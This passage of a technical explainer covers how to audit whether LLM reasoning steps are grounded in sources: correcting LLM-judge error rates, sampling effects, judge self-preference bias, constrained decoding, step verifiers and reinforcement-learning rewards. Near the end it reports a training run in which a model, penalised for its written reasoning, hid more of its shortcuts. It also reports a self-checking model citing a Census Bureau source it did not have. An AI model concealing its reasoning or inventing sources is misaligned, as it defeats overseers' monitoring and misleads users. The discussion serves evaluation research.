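| Corrected, treating the judge's error rates as exact | 64% | ±7.9 |
| Corrected, with error rates estimated from 220 labels | 64% | ±11.4 |
| Human labels alone | 64% | ±6.4 |
| Human labels combined with the judge's verdicts | 64% | ±5.6 |

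The raw rate has the narrowest margin, but its interval excludes the corrected estimate. The correction widens the margin because it divides by $a - b$, which is 0.55 here. If the judge barely distinguished grounded from ungrounded steps, $a - b$ would be close to zero and the margin would be so wide that the corrected figure would be almost useless.

In this example, the auditor would do better to use the human labels alone, since they give the same estimate of 64% (140 of 220) with a much smaller margin of error. Lee, Zeng and colleagues work out when this happens. By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on both kinds of step must be right at least 85% of the time to improve on the same number of human labels, even if it grades unlimited steps. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of human preferences, was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on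 an easier benchmark.

The last row of the table uses prediction-powered inference, one of the methods compared in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). It starts from the human rate and adjusts it by part of the difference between the judge's pass rates on the two samples:

$$\hat{\theta} = h + \lambda(p - p_h)$$

Here $h$ is the share of labelled steps that people found grounded, $p_h$ is the share of labelled steps that the judge passed, and $\lambda$ is a weight chosen to minimise the variance. The judge passed 75% of both samples, so the estimate stays at 64%, but the extra verdicts reduce the margin of error.

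This is the best choice when people have labelled a random sample from the audited model. Rogan and Gladen's formula is more useful when the labels come from a sample with a different share of grounded steps, because it needs only the judge's error rates to stay the same.

An auditor can also find the interval by resampling. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to judge whether items from different reviews of a paper were similar, resampled its 82 papers with replacement 10,000 times, keeping each paper's items together. Each time, it also redrew the judge's error rates and applied the correction. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. In an audit of reasoning, the auditor would redraw whole chains, or whole passages if several questions share the same one. Anglin's simulations suggest that this works for clusters of about three items if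 the auditor adds a small adjustment for extreme rates. With about 30 items per cluster, redrawing the items within each cluster as well was more accurate.

### How the sample changes the figure

A random sample of benchmark questions gives an estimate for that benchmark, whose questions may not resemble what people ask in practice. Even on the same benchmark, the estimate can vary widely depending on how the chains are chosen.

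An auditor who oversamples hard cases will usually find more ungrounded steps, which helps in comparing judges or finding errors. If the share of hard cases is known, weighting can recover the overall rate. Suppose 20% of chains are hard, and the auditor samples 100 hard chains and 100 others of the same length. If 45% of the steps in the hard chains are grounded and 80% in the others, the unweighted rate is 62.5%, but the rate for all chains is 73% ($0.2 \times 45 + 0.8 \times 80$).

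Auditing only chains with correct answers tends to raise the measured share of grounded steps. In the invented audit, if 120 of the 200 chains reach the right answer, 75% of their steps are grounded, and 47% of steps in the other 80 are grounded, the reported rate would be 75% instead of 64%. The higher figure is a fair measure of how well the model supports its correct answers, but readers could easily mistake it for the rate over all its reasoning.

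Excluding malformed responses can have a similar effect. The 40 unreadable responses in the invented audit might contain another 128 steps (3.2 each). Counting these as failures lowers the rate from 64% to 53% (407 of 768). Both figures are valid, but the first describes what the model writes when it follows the format, while the second is closer to what someone relying on the system would get. The 10 abstentions contain no steps, so they belong in a separate count. Otherwise, a model could seem more reliable by answering only easy questions.

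When comparing two models, the auditor should give them the same questions and analyse the difference on each one. Miller recommends this because the same questions tend to be difficult for different models. If the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them by question halves the variance of the difference.

### When the judge and the model are related

A judge may be too lenient with its own model family. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark of whether responses stick to a supplied document, found that judges rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on pass-or-fail criteria that a program could check. On code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly passed its own failures 1.8 times as often as those of unrelated models. For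 GPT-5 the ratio was 20, but its verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so that ratio reflects few errors. On simple instructions such as "no commas", the bias was smaller and mostly not statistically significant.

The evidence is mixed on whether hiding the model's name reduces judge bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding the name removed only about 8% of the bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), self-preference disappeared when judges didn't know the source, but they were rating sets of story constraints chosen from a shared pool, which have no writing style. This suggests that judges may favour familiar wording, which remains when the name is hidden.

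*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this explanation. For judges from four open-weight families, text from their own family was easier to predict, and controlling for this reduced the measured preference by 61%.

Awuni and colleagues also show that a judge's bias toward its own model family is better measured by holding the answers fixed and changing the judge than by comparing how one judge rates its own family and others. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of comparisons with a Qwen judge and 54.4% with other judges, while Yi's won 49.7% with a Yi judge and 42.1% with others, so both families gained 7.6 points from their own judge. Comparing one judge's ratings across families made Qwen look strongly biased, with a difference of 16 points, and Yi unbiased, because Qwen's answers were better to begin with and Yi's were worse.

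A second judge alone is not enough for this test. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), GPT-5.1 gave its own outputs an average faithfulness score of 0.879, compared with 0.860 from Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.1 might favour its own outputs, or it might be more lenient with everyone. To separate these, both judges also have to grade another model:

| Invented pass rates | Model A's steps | Model B's steps |
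|---|---:|---:|
| Judge from A's family | 78% | 70% |
| Judge from B's family | 72% | 70% |

If changing the judge adds 6 points to model A's score and nothing to model B's, general leniency can't explain the difference. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports this kind of comparison for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, using detailed grading criteria. Luna's answers scored 1.3 points higher when Luna judged them, but Sonnet's scored 2.2 points lower when Sonnet did, so there was no sign that both models prefer their own answers.

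Human labels provide a more direct test of family bias, since an auditor can use them to compare how often the judge accepts ungrounded steps from its own family and from others. Suppose the judge accepts 48% of ungrounded steps from its own family and 32% from others, and the audited model belongs to the judge's family. Correcting with the 32% rate would give an estimate of 68% grounded steps, while the right rate of 48% gives 57%. Human labels on the audited model's steps therefore correct for family bias as well as ordinary errors. Without them, a judge from an unrelated family is safer. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from several families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

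### Reporting checklist

A reader needs the following details to interpret a grounding rate or compare it with another:

| Item | Entry for the invented audit |
|---|---|
| Source and version | The documents supplied with each question, with the benchmark's release number |
| Unit | One sentence that states a fact or draws an inference |
| Denominator | All 640 steps from 200 chains, pooled |
| Malformed and abstained outputs | 40 malformed responses and 10 abstentions, both left out; 53% if malformed steps count as ungrounded |
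| Judge accuracy | Accepts 95% of grounded steps (interval 90% to 98%) and 40% of ungrounded ones (30% to 51%), based on 220 labelled steps from the audited model; also the judge's name, version and prompt |
| Sample | 250 random questions from the benchmark |
| Result and interval | 75% raw; 64% after combining human labels with the judge's verdicts (interval 58% to 69%, allowing for clustering by chain) |

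## What happens when models are constrained or trained to stay grounded

Developers can limit what a model writes, check each step as the model writes it, or train the model to prefer grounded steps. Any of these can raise a grounding score. Knowing whether the answers also improved helps readers interpret the higher score.

### Blocking paths that are not in the graph

GCR, the successor to RoG, makes it impossible for the model to write an invalid step. It answers a question as follows:

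1. A program collects every path of up to two links that starts at an entity in the question, and writes each path as text.
2. It splits the text into tokens, the short pieces that a model writes one at a time, and stores them in a prefix tree. Paths that begin the same way share a branch until they differ.
3. A Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on paths from Freebase, writes a path. At each token, the program blocks any continuation that would leave the tree.
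4. Once the path is complete, the restriction ends and the model writes a candidate answer.
5. A larger general model, such as GPT-4o-mini, reads the ten most probable paths with their candidate answers and writes the final answer.

The restriction multiplies the model's probability for each token by 1 or 0:

$$C(w_1, \ldots, w_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if a stored path begins with } w_1, \ldots, w_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

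If the model has written "Justin Bieber → people.person." and its most likely continuation is "son", but no stored path continues that way, the probability of "son" is set to 0. The model then has to generate something else, such as "parents". The constraint also prevents missing separators and other format errors. Every path therefore has a validity ratio of 100%, even when the model has learned little that is relevant to the question.

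To measure the effect of the restriction, Luo and colleagues removed it and checked what share of the correct answers came with a path that exists in the graph. The share had been 100% on both WebQSP and CWQ. On CWQ it fell to 48.1%, although the system answered almost as many questions correctly. On WebQSP, both the share and the accuracy fell.

A correct answer can come with a false path. In one of the paper's examples, the model was asked where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from. Without the restriction, it wrote a path giving his birthplace as Tampa, then correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama". The answer contradicts the path, so it probably came from the model's memory. With the restriction, the path led to Mobile. If such cases are common on CWQ, they would explain why the restriction fixed so many paths but so few answers.

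The 48.1% covers only correct answers, so it is not the share of valid paths overall. It also counts whole paths rather than individual steps. If each path had two steps and errors in them were independent, it would correspond to about 69% valid steps. That is close to the 67% in the audit of RoG, but the model and benchmark were different.

### What "zero hallucination" covers

Luo and colleagues say GCR has zero hallucination, by which they mean that every path is in the graph. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in their November survey, *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*, that the restriction does not apply to the candidate answers or the final answer. Either could still contradict the path.

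The path may also be irrelevant or fail to establish the answer. For a question about who the historian Niall Ferguson's wife is, GCR generated a path from Ferguson to his son Thomas, and from Thomas to his parent Ayaan Hirsi Ali. The answer is correct and both links are in the graph, but they show only that Ferguson and Hirsi Ali have a child together, not that they are married. The same relations could lead to a former partner.

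Luo and colleagues ran several variants of GCR that show how much depends on choosing the right paths. All the paths in this table are valid:

| Variant | WebQSP F1 | CWQ F1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full system, with ChatGPT as the general model | 73.2 | 60.9 |
| General model reads every stored path | 52.9 | 37.5 |
| Candidate answers only, no general model | 57.0 | 39.4 |
| Path model without fine-tuning | 10.3 | not reported |

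The validity ratio would be 100% in every row, but F1 on WebQSP ranges from 10.3 to 73.2. In the third row, the candidate answers had a precision of 32.8% on CWQ, so about two thirds of the answers that came with a valid path were wrong.

The restriction can force the model into an unhelpful path. If the graph lacks a fact the question needs, the model has no way to mark it as missing within the path and must complete one of the stored paths. The two-link limit has a similar effect on CWQ questions that need three or more links. An unrestricted model might have supplied the missing fact from memory, ungrounded but possibly true. Some of the rise to 100% may therefore come from replacing true, ungrounded steps with grounded steps that don't help.

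### Restricting one triple at a time

*Decoding on Graphs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) restricts single triples instead of whole paths. The model receives a small graph, averaging about 120 triples for WebQSP and CWQ, and can write ordinary text. When it starts a triple, a program allows only those that contain an entity from the question or an earlier triple. For example, if the question is about the film *Blue Hawaii*, the first triple must include the film. After the model picks the triple that gives Hawaii as a filming location, the program adds Hawaii's other triples to the prefix tree of allowed triples. The model can then comment on what it found, start another triple or answer.

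This lets the chain branch, since two triples can start from the same entity. For example, a question that sets two conditions on one film needs a triple for each, which a single GCR path cannot provide. But the text between the triples is unrestricted, so the model could put an unsupported claim there, and an audit that checked only the triples would miss it.

The method needs no training, and Li and colleagues report that on three benchmarks it did better than the other training-free methods they tested. They left out questions whose answer was missing from the graph, because the models otherwise tended to answer from memory. Excluding these questions gives a cleaner test of reasoning over a graph, but it also removes the cases where a restriction is most likely to force an irrelevant step. For one benchmark, a language model extracted the graph from Wikipedia passages, so a triple can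 be valid in the graph even though it misstates the passage it came from.

### Choosing each step from existing neighbours

GCR and Decoding on Graphs both need control over the model's token probabilities, which providers of closed models generally don't offer. FiDeLiS, the method by Sui and colleagues, works with closed models because it gives them a list of existing steps to choose from:

1. A program collects the pairs of relation and entity that lead from the current entity. It ranks them by how well they match keywords from the question, and also considers where each could lead next.
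2. The model chooses the most promising pairs, which lets the search follow several paths at once.
3. The model rewrites the question as a statement with a gap, fills the gap with the entity it has reached, and judges whether the statement follows from the path. If it does, the search stops. If not, the search moves on to the next set of neighbours.

For the question about Justin Bieber's brother, the statement after one step would be "Jeremy Bieber is Justin Bieber's brother". In the path, Jeremy is Justin's parent, so the statement doesn't follow and the search should continue. After the next step, the statement "Jaxon Bieber is Justin Bieber's brother" follows from the path, and the search can stop.

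The stopping test checks relevance, which the validity ratio does not. It should reject the path to Jeremy's ex-wife and stop the path about the Iranian rial at "Islamic republic" instead of letting it return to Iran. The list makes the steps valid, but a language model still judges whether they support the answer, and it may approve a statement because it has memorized the fact. For example, it might accept the path through Hirsi Ali and Ferguson's son as proof that they are married.

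### Checking steps during generation

SAFE, from April 2026, lets the model write a step freely and then checks it against the supplied passages. Its verifier sorts faulty steps into four classes:

| Class | What is wrong with the step |
|---|---|
| Procedural | It repeats an earlier step, digresses or continues after the answer is clear |
| Attribution | It states something the passages lack or contradict, overlooks a fact they contain, or skips a necessary link |
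| Logical | It infers a relation that does not follow from the earlier steps |
| Final answer | The answer does not follow from the chain |

The verifier also diagnoses the fault and gives guidance on what to do next, and the model has up to three attempts to fix the step. In one case, the model was asked whether Missisa Lake and Lake Eden are in the same country. It wrote that Lake Eden is in New York, because one passage describes a place there called Eden, and then approved this step when checking its own work. The SAFE verifier found that another passage puts Lake Eden in Alberta and directed the model to correct the location.

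Kwon and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on 3,000 multi-hop questions. The table gives the average share of correct answers:

| Method | All three benchmarks | MuSiQue only |
|---|---:|---:|
| No checking | 76.7% | 63.9% |
| The model checks its own steps | 75.2% | 63.3% |
| SAFE | 85.6% | 75.6% |

Self-checking made the answers slightly worse on average and sometimes introduced ungrounded steps. One question was about the population of Tucson in 1900, which a passage gave as 7,531. The self-checking model switched to Phoenix, found no figure for it in the passages, and generated a suggestion to use external sources. It then wrote that the population was 10,611 "according to the United States Census Bureau", although it had no such source.

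The models' similar scores with SAFE suggest that the verifier took over part of the reasoning, so the gain does not mean that the models became better at reasoning from the passages by themselves. The five models scored from 66.6% to 80.7% without checking, but from 84.3% to 86.3% with SAFE. The verifier had been trained on questions from the same three benchmarks, and its guidance can contain the right fact, as with Lake Eden. The guidance mattered more than the diagnosis. Llama 3.1 8B answered 77.9% of questions correctly with only the diagnosis and 85.4% with only the guidance.

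The published results also report the accuracy of the answers, not the share of grounded steps in the corrected chains. The verifier's flags can't replace that measurement, because 64.1% of them were for procedural errors, such as repeating a step, which can occur even when a passage supports the step. The verifier also checks for procedural errors first, so it would label an unsupported digression as a digression rather than as ungrounded. Measuring how much SAFE improves grounding would require labeling the steps of the finished chains as grounded or not, with and without the verifier.

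SAFE has an advantage over a fixed graph when evidence is missing, because it can add to the source, whereas a prefix tree limits the model to facts already stored. Kwon and colleagues removed one necessary passage from each question and trained the verifier to write a search query when it detected a gap. With the passages these searches found, average accuracy on a smaller sample rose from 44.9% to 85.8%.

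### Rewarding grounded steps in training

The methods above use a checker or a restriction whenever the model runs. Training could make this unnecessary if the model learned to write grounded steps unaided. Pham and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several responses to each question and training makes the higher-reward responses more likely.

One version of the training rewarded only the answer, with its F1 score, and penalised responses in the wrong format. Another added a reward for the steps:

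$$R_{\text{steps}} = \frac{\text{steps judged faithful}}{\text{all steps}}$$

A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the GRACE training set, judged the steps during training. Afterwards, two larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, scored the share of faithful steps:

| Model | Reward | Faithful steps, Qwen judge | Faithful steps, Gemma judge | Answer F1, Wikipedia questions | Answer F1, logic questions |
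|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Before training | 67.7 | 68.2 | 17.7 | 50.7 |
| | Answer only | 63.6 | 64.8 | 39.1 | 53.5 |
| | Answer and steps | 74.6 | 74.1 | 40.1 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 77.3 | 74.3 | 49.1 | 69.5 |
| | Answer only | 77.7 | 75.6 | 53.8 | 70.2 |
| | Answer and steps | 78.7 | 76.2 | 55.2 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Before training | 78.3 | 78.4 | 53.2 | 69.7 |
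| | Answer only | 76.1 | 77.5 | 60.2 | 73.5 |
| | Answer and steps | 79.1 | 79.8 | 63.5 | 73.9 |

Better answers are not good evidence of better grounding. Rewarding only the answer more than doubled the smallest model's F1 on the Wikipedia questions but made its steps less faithful. This is plausible because a correct guess gets the same reward as a grounded deduction. The largest model also became slightly less faithful, while the middle one became slightly more faithful.

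Adding the step reward gave the highest faithfulness scores for all three models, but the effect was large only for the smallest. Qwen3-8B scored 0.8 points higher than the untrained model according to one judge and 1.4 points higher according to the other. The paper gives no margins of error, so gains this small may be due to chance.

Two features of the experiment could also inflate the scores. Qwen and Gemma models produced both the labels in the GRACE training set and the final scores, so the trained models may have learned what these judges accept. Agreement between the two final judges is therefore weaker evidence that the scores are accurate. The reward is also a share of all steps, so a model could raise it by adding easy steps that restate a passage, without removing any unsupported claims. To rule out these effects, people would need to label a sample of the chains and count the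 ungrounded steps in each.

### Giving credit to individual steps

Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, a method from February, address a weakness of rewarding whole responses. If one of five steps is unsupported but the answer is right, an answer reward reinforces all five. FaithRL compares each response with others to the same question and then treats its steps separately:

| Response | Supported step | Unsupported step |
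|---|---|---|
| Better than the average for the question | Reinforce | Ignore |
| Worse than average | Ignore | Penalise |

This training therefore doesn't reinforce unsupported steps that happen to lead to a correct answer, or discourage sound steps that come before a final mistake.

The method also gives a reward for the answer that depends on the model's starting ability. If the model initially answers 59% of questions correctly and 16% wrongly, and declines the rest, a correct answer scores 0.16, a wrong answer scores −0.59, and declining an answerable question scores 0. For some training questions, the passages lack a necessary document, so the correct response is to decline.

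During training, the share of faithful steps written by Qwen2.5-7B rose from 51.4% to 82.5%. Two methods that reward only the outcome did not raise it meaningfully. This fits the GRACE result that an answer reward does little for grounding, but the two scores have different definitions. Gui and colleagues compare each step with the minimal set of facts needed for the answer. A step that correctly reports an unnecessary fact from a passage would count as grounded in this report but unfaithful by their test. Part of the 31-point rise may therefore come from the model reporting fewer unnecessary facts.

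An appendix to the paper gives a less favourable result. To test the assumptions behind their theory, Gui and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B judge responses to 39,876 questions before and after training:

| Chains that met the condition | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| All steps strictly faithful | 14,355 (36%) | 10,208 (26%) |
| All the necessary evidence used | 10,288 (26%) | 15,392 (39%) |

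The share of faithful steps rose, while the share of chains with no unfaithful step fell. This could happen if the trained model wrote longer chains, since each extra step could be unfaithful. The judge in the appendix may also have applied a stricter test. Either way, the appendix is a reason to report both scores. Someone who checks individual facts would probably prefer the trained model, but someone who needs a whole chain free of unsupported steps might not.

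### Does training change the behaviour or only the text?

Rewarding a model for what it writes in its reasoning may change the writing without changing how the model reaches its answers. A model that relies on memorized facts could learn to omit them and cite a passage instead. In the chain about Majstorović's club, the model explicitly wrote that Bromma is a district of Stockholm. A model trained this way might drop that sentence, cite the passage about the "Stockholm rival", and still choose Stockholm based on the memorized fact.

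Google reports a related effect in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but this did not mean that the model took fewer. The share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

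In the Google case, the written reasoning was useful because it revealed what the model was doing, and the penalty made it less informative. An audit of grounding instead evaluates the text itself, so training that reduces invented claims helps the reader whatever happened inside the model. But this training carries a similar risk when a developer also uses the chain to find out where an answer came from. An openly ungrounded step shows that the model went beyond its source, and rewarding grounded steps encourages the model to hide this.

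The training results partly answer the objection. In GRACE's experiment, adding the step reward raised answer F1 in all six comparisons with the answer reward alone, by 0.4 to 3.3 points. We would have little reason to expect better answers if training had changed only the wording. But the gains are small, and a better answer can still come from memory.

FaithRL gives more direct evidence, because declining to answer when a document is missing is a change in behaviour. The table shows its results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three benchmarks. Correct responses include declining when the evidence is missing:

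| Training | Correct responses | Wrong answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary answer reward | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| Ordinary answer reward with credit for steps | 77.8% | 12.0% |
| FaithRL's answer reward, no credit for steps | 79.8% | 8.8% |
| Full FaithRL | 82.4% | 7.3% |

Most of the fall in wrong answers came from the new answer reward. Credit for steps helped when combined with the answer reward, but on its own it lowered correct responses by 5 points.

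A better test would be to edit the source. An experimenter could replace Stockholm with another city in the passages about the club, add a passage about that city's airport, and run the model before and after training. If training made the model rely more on the passages, it should name the new airport more often after training. If it still answered Arlanda while its steps cited the edited passages, training would have improved the citations without making the model use the source.
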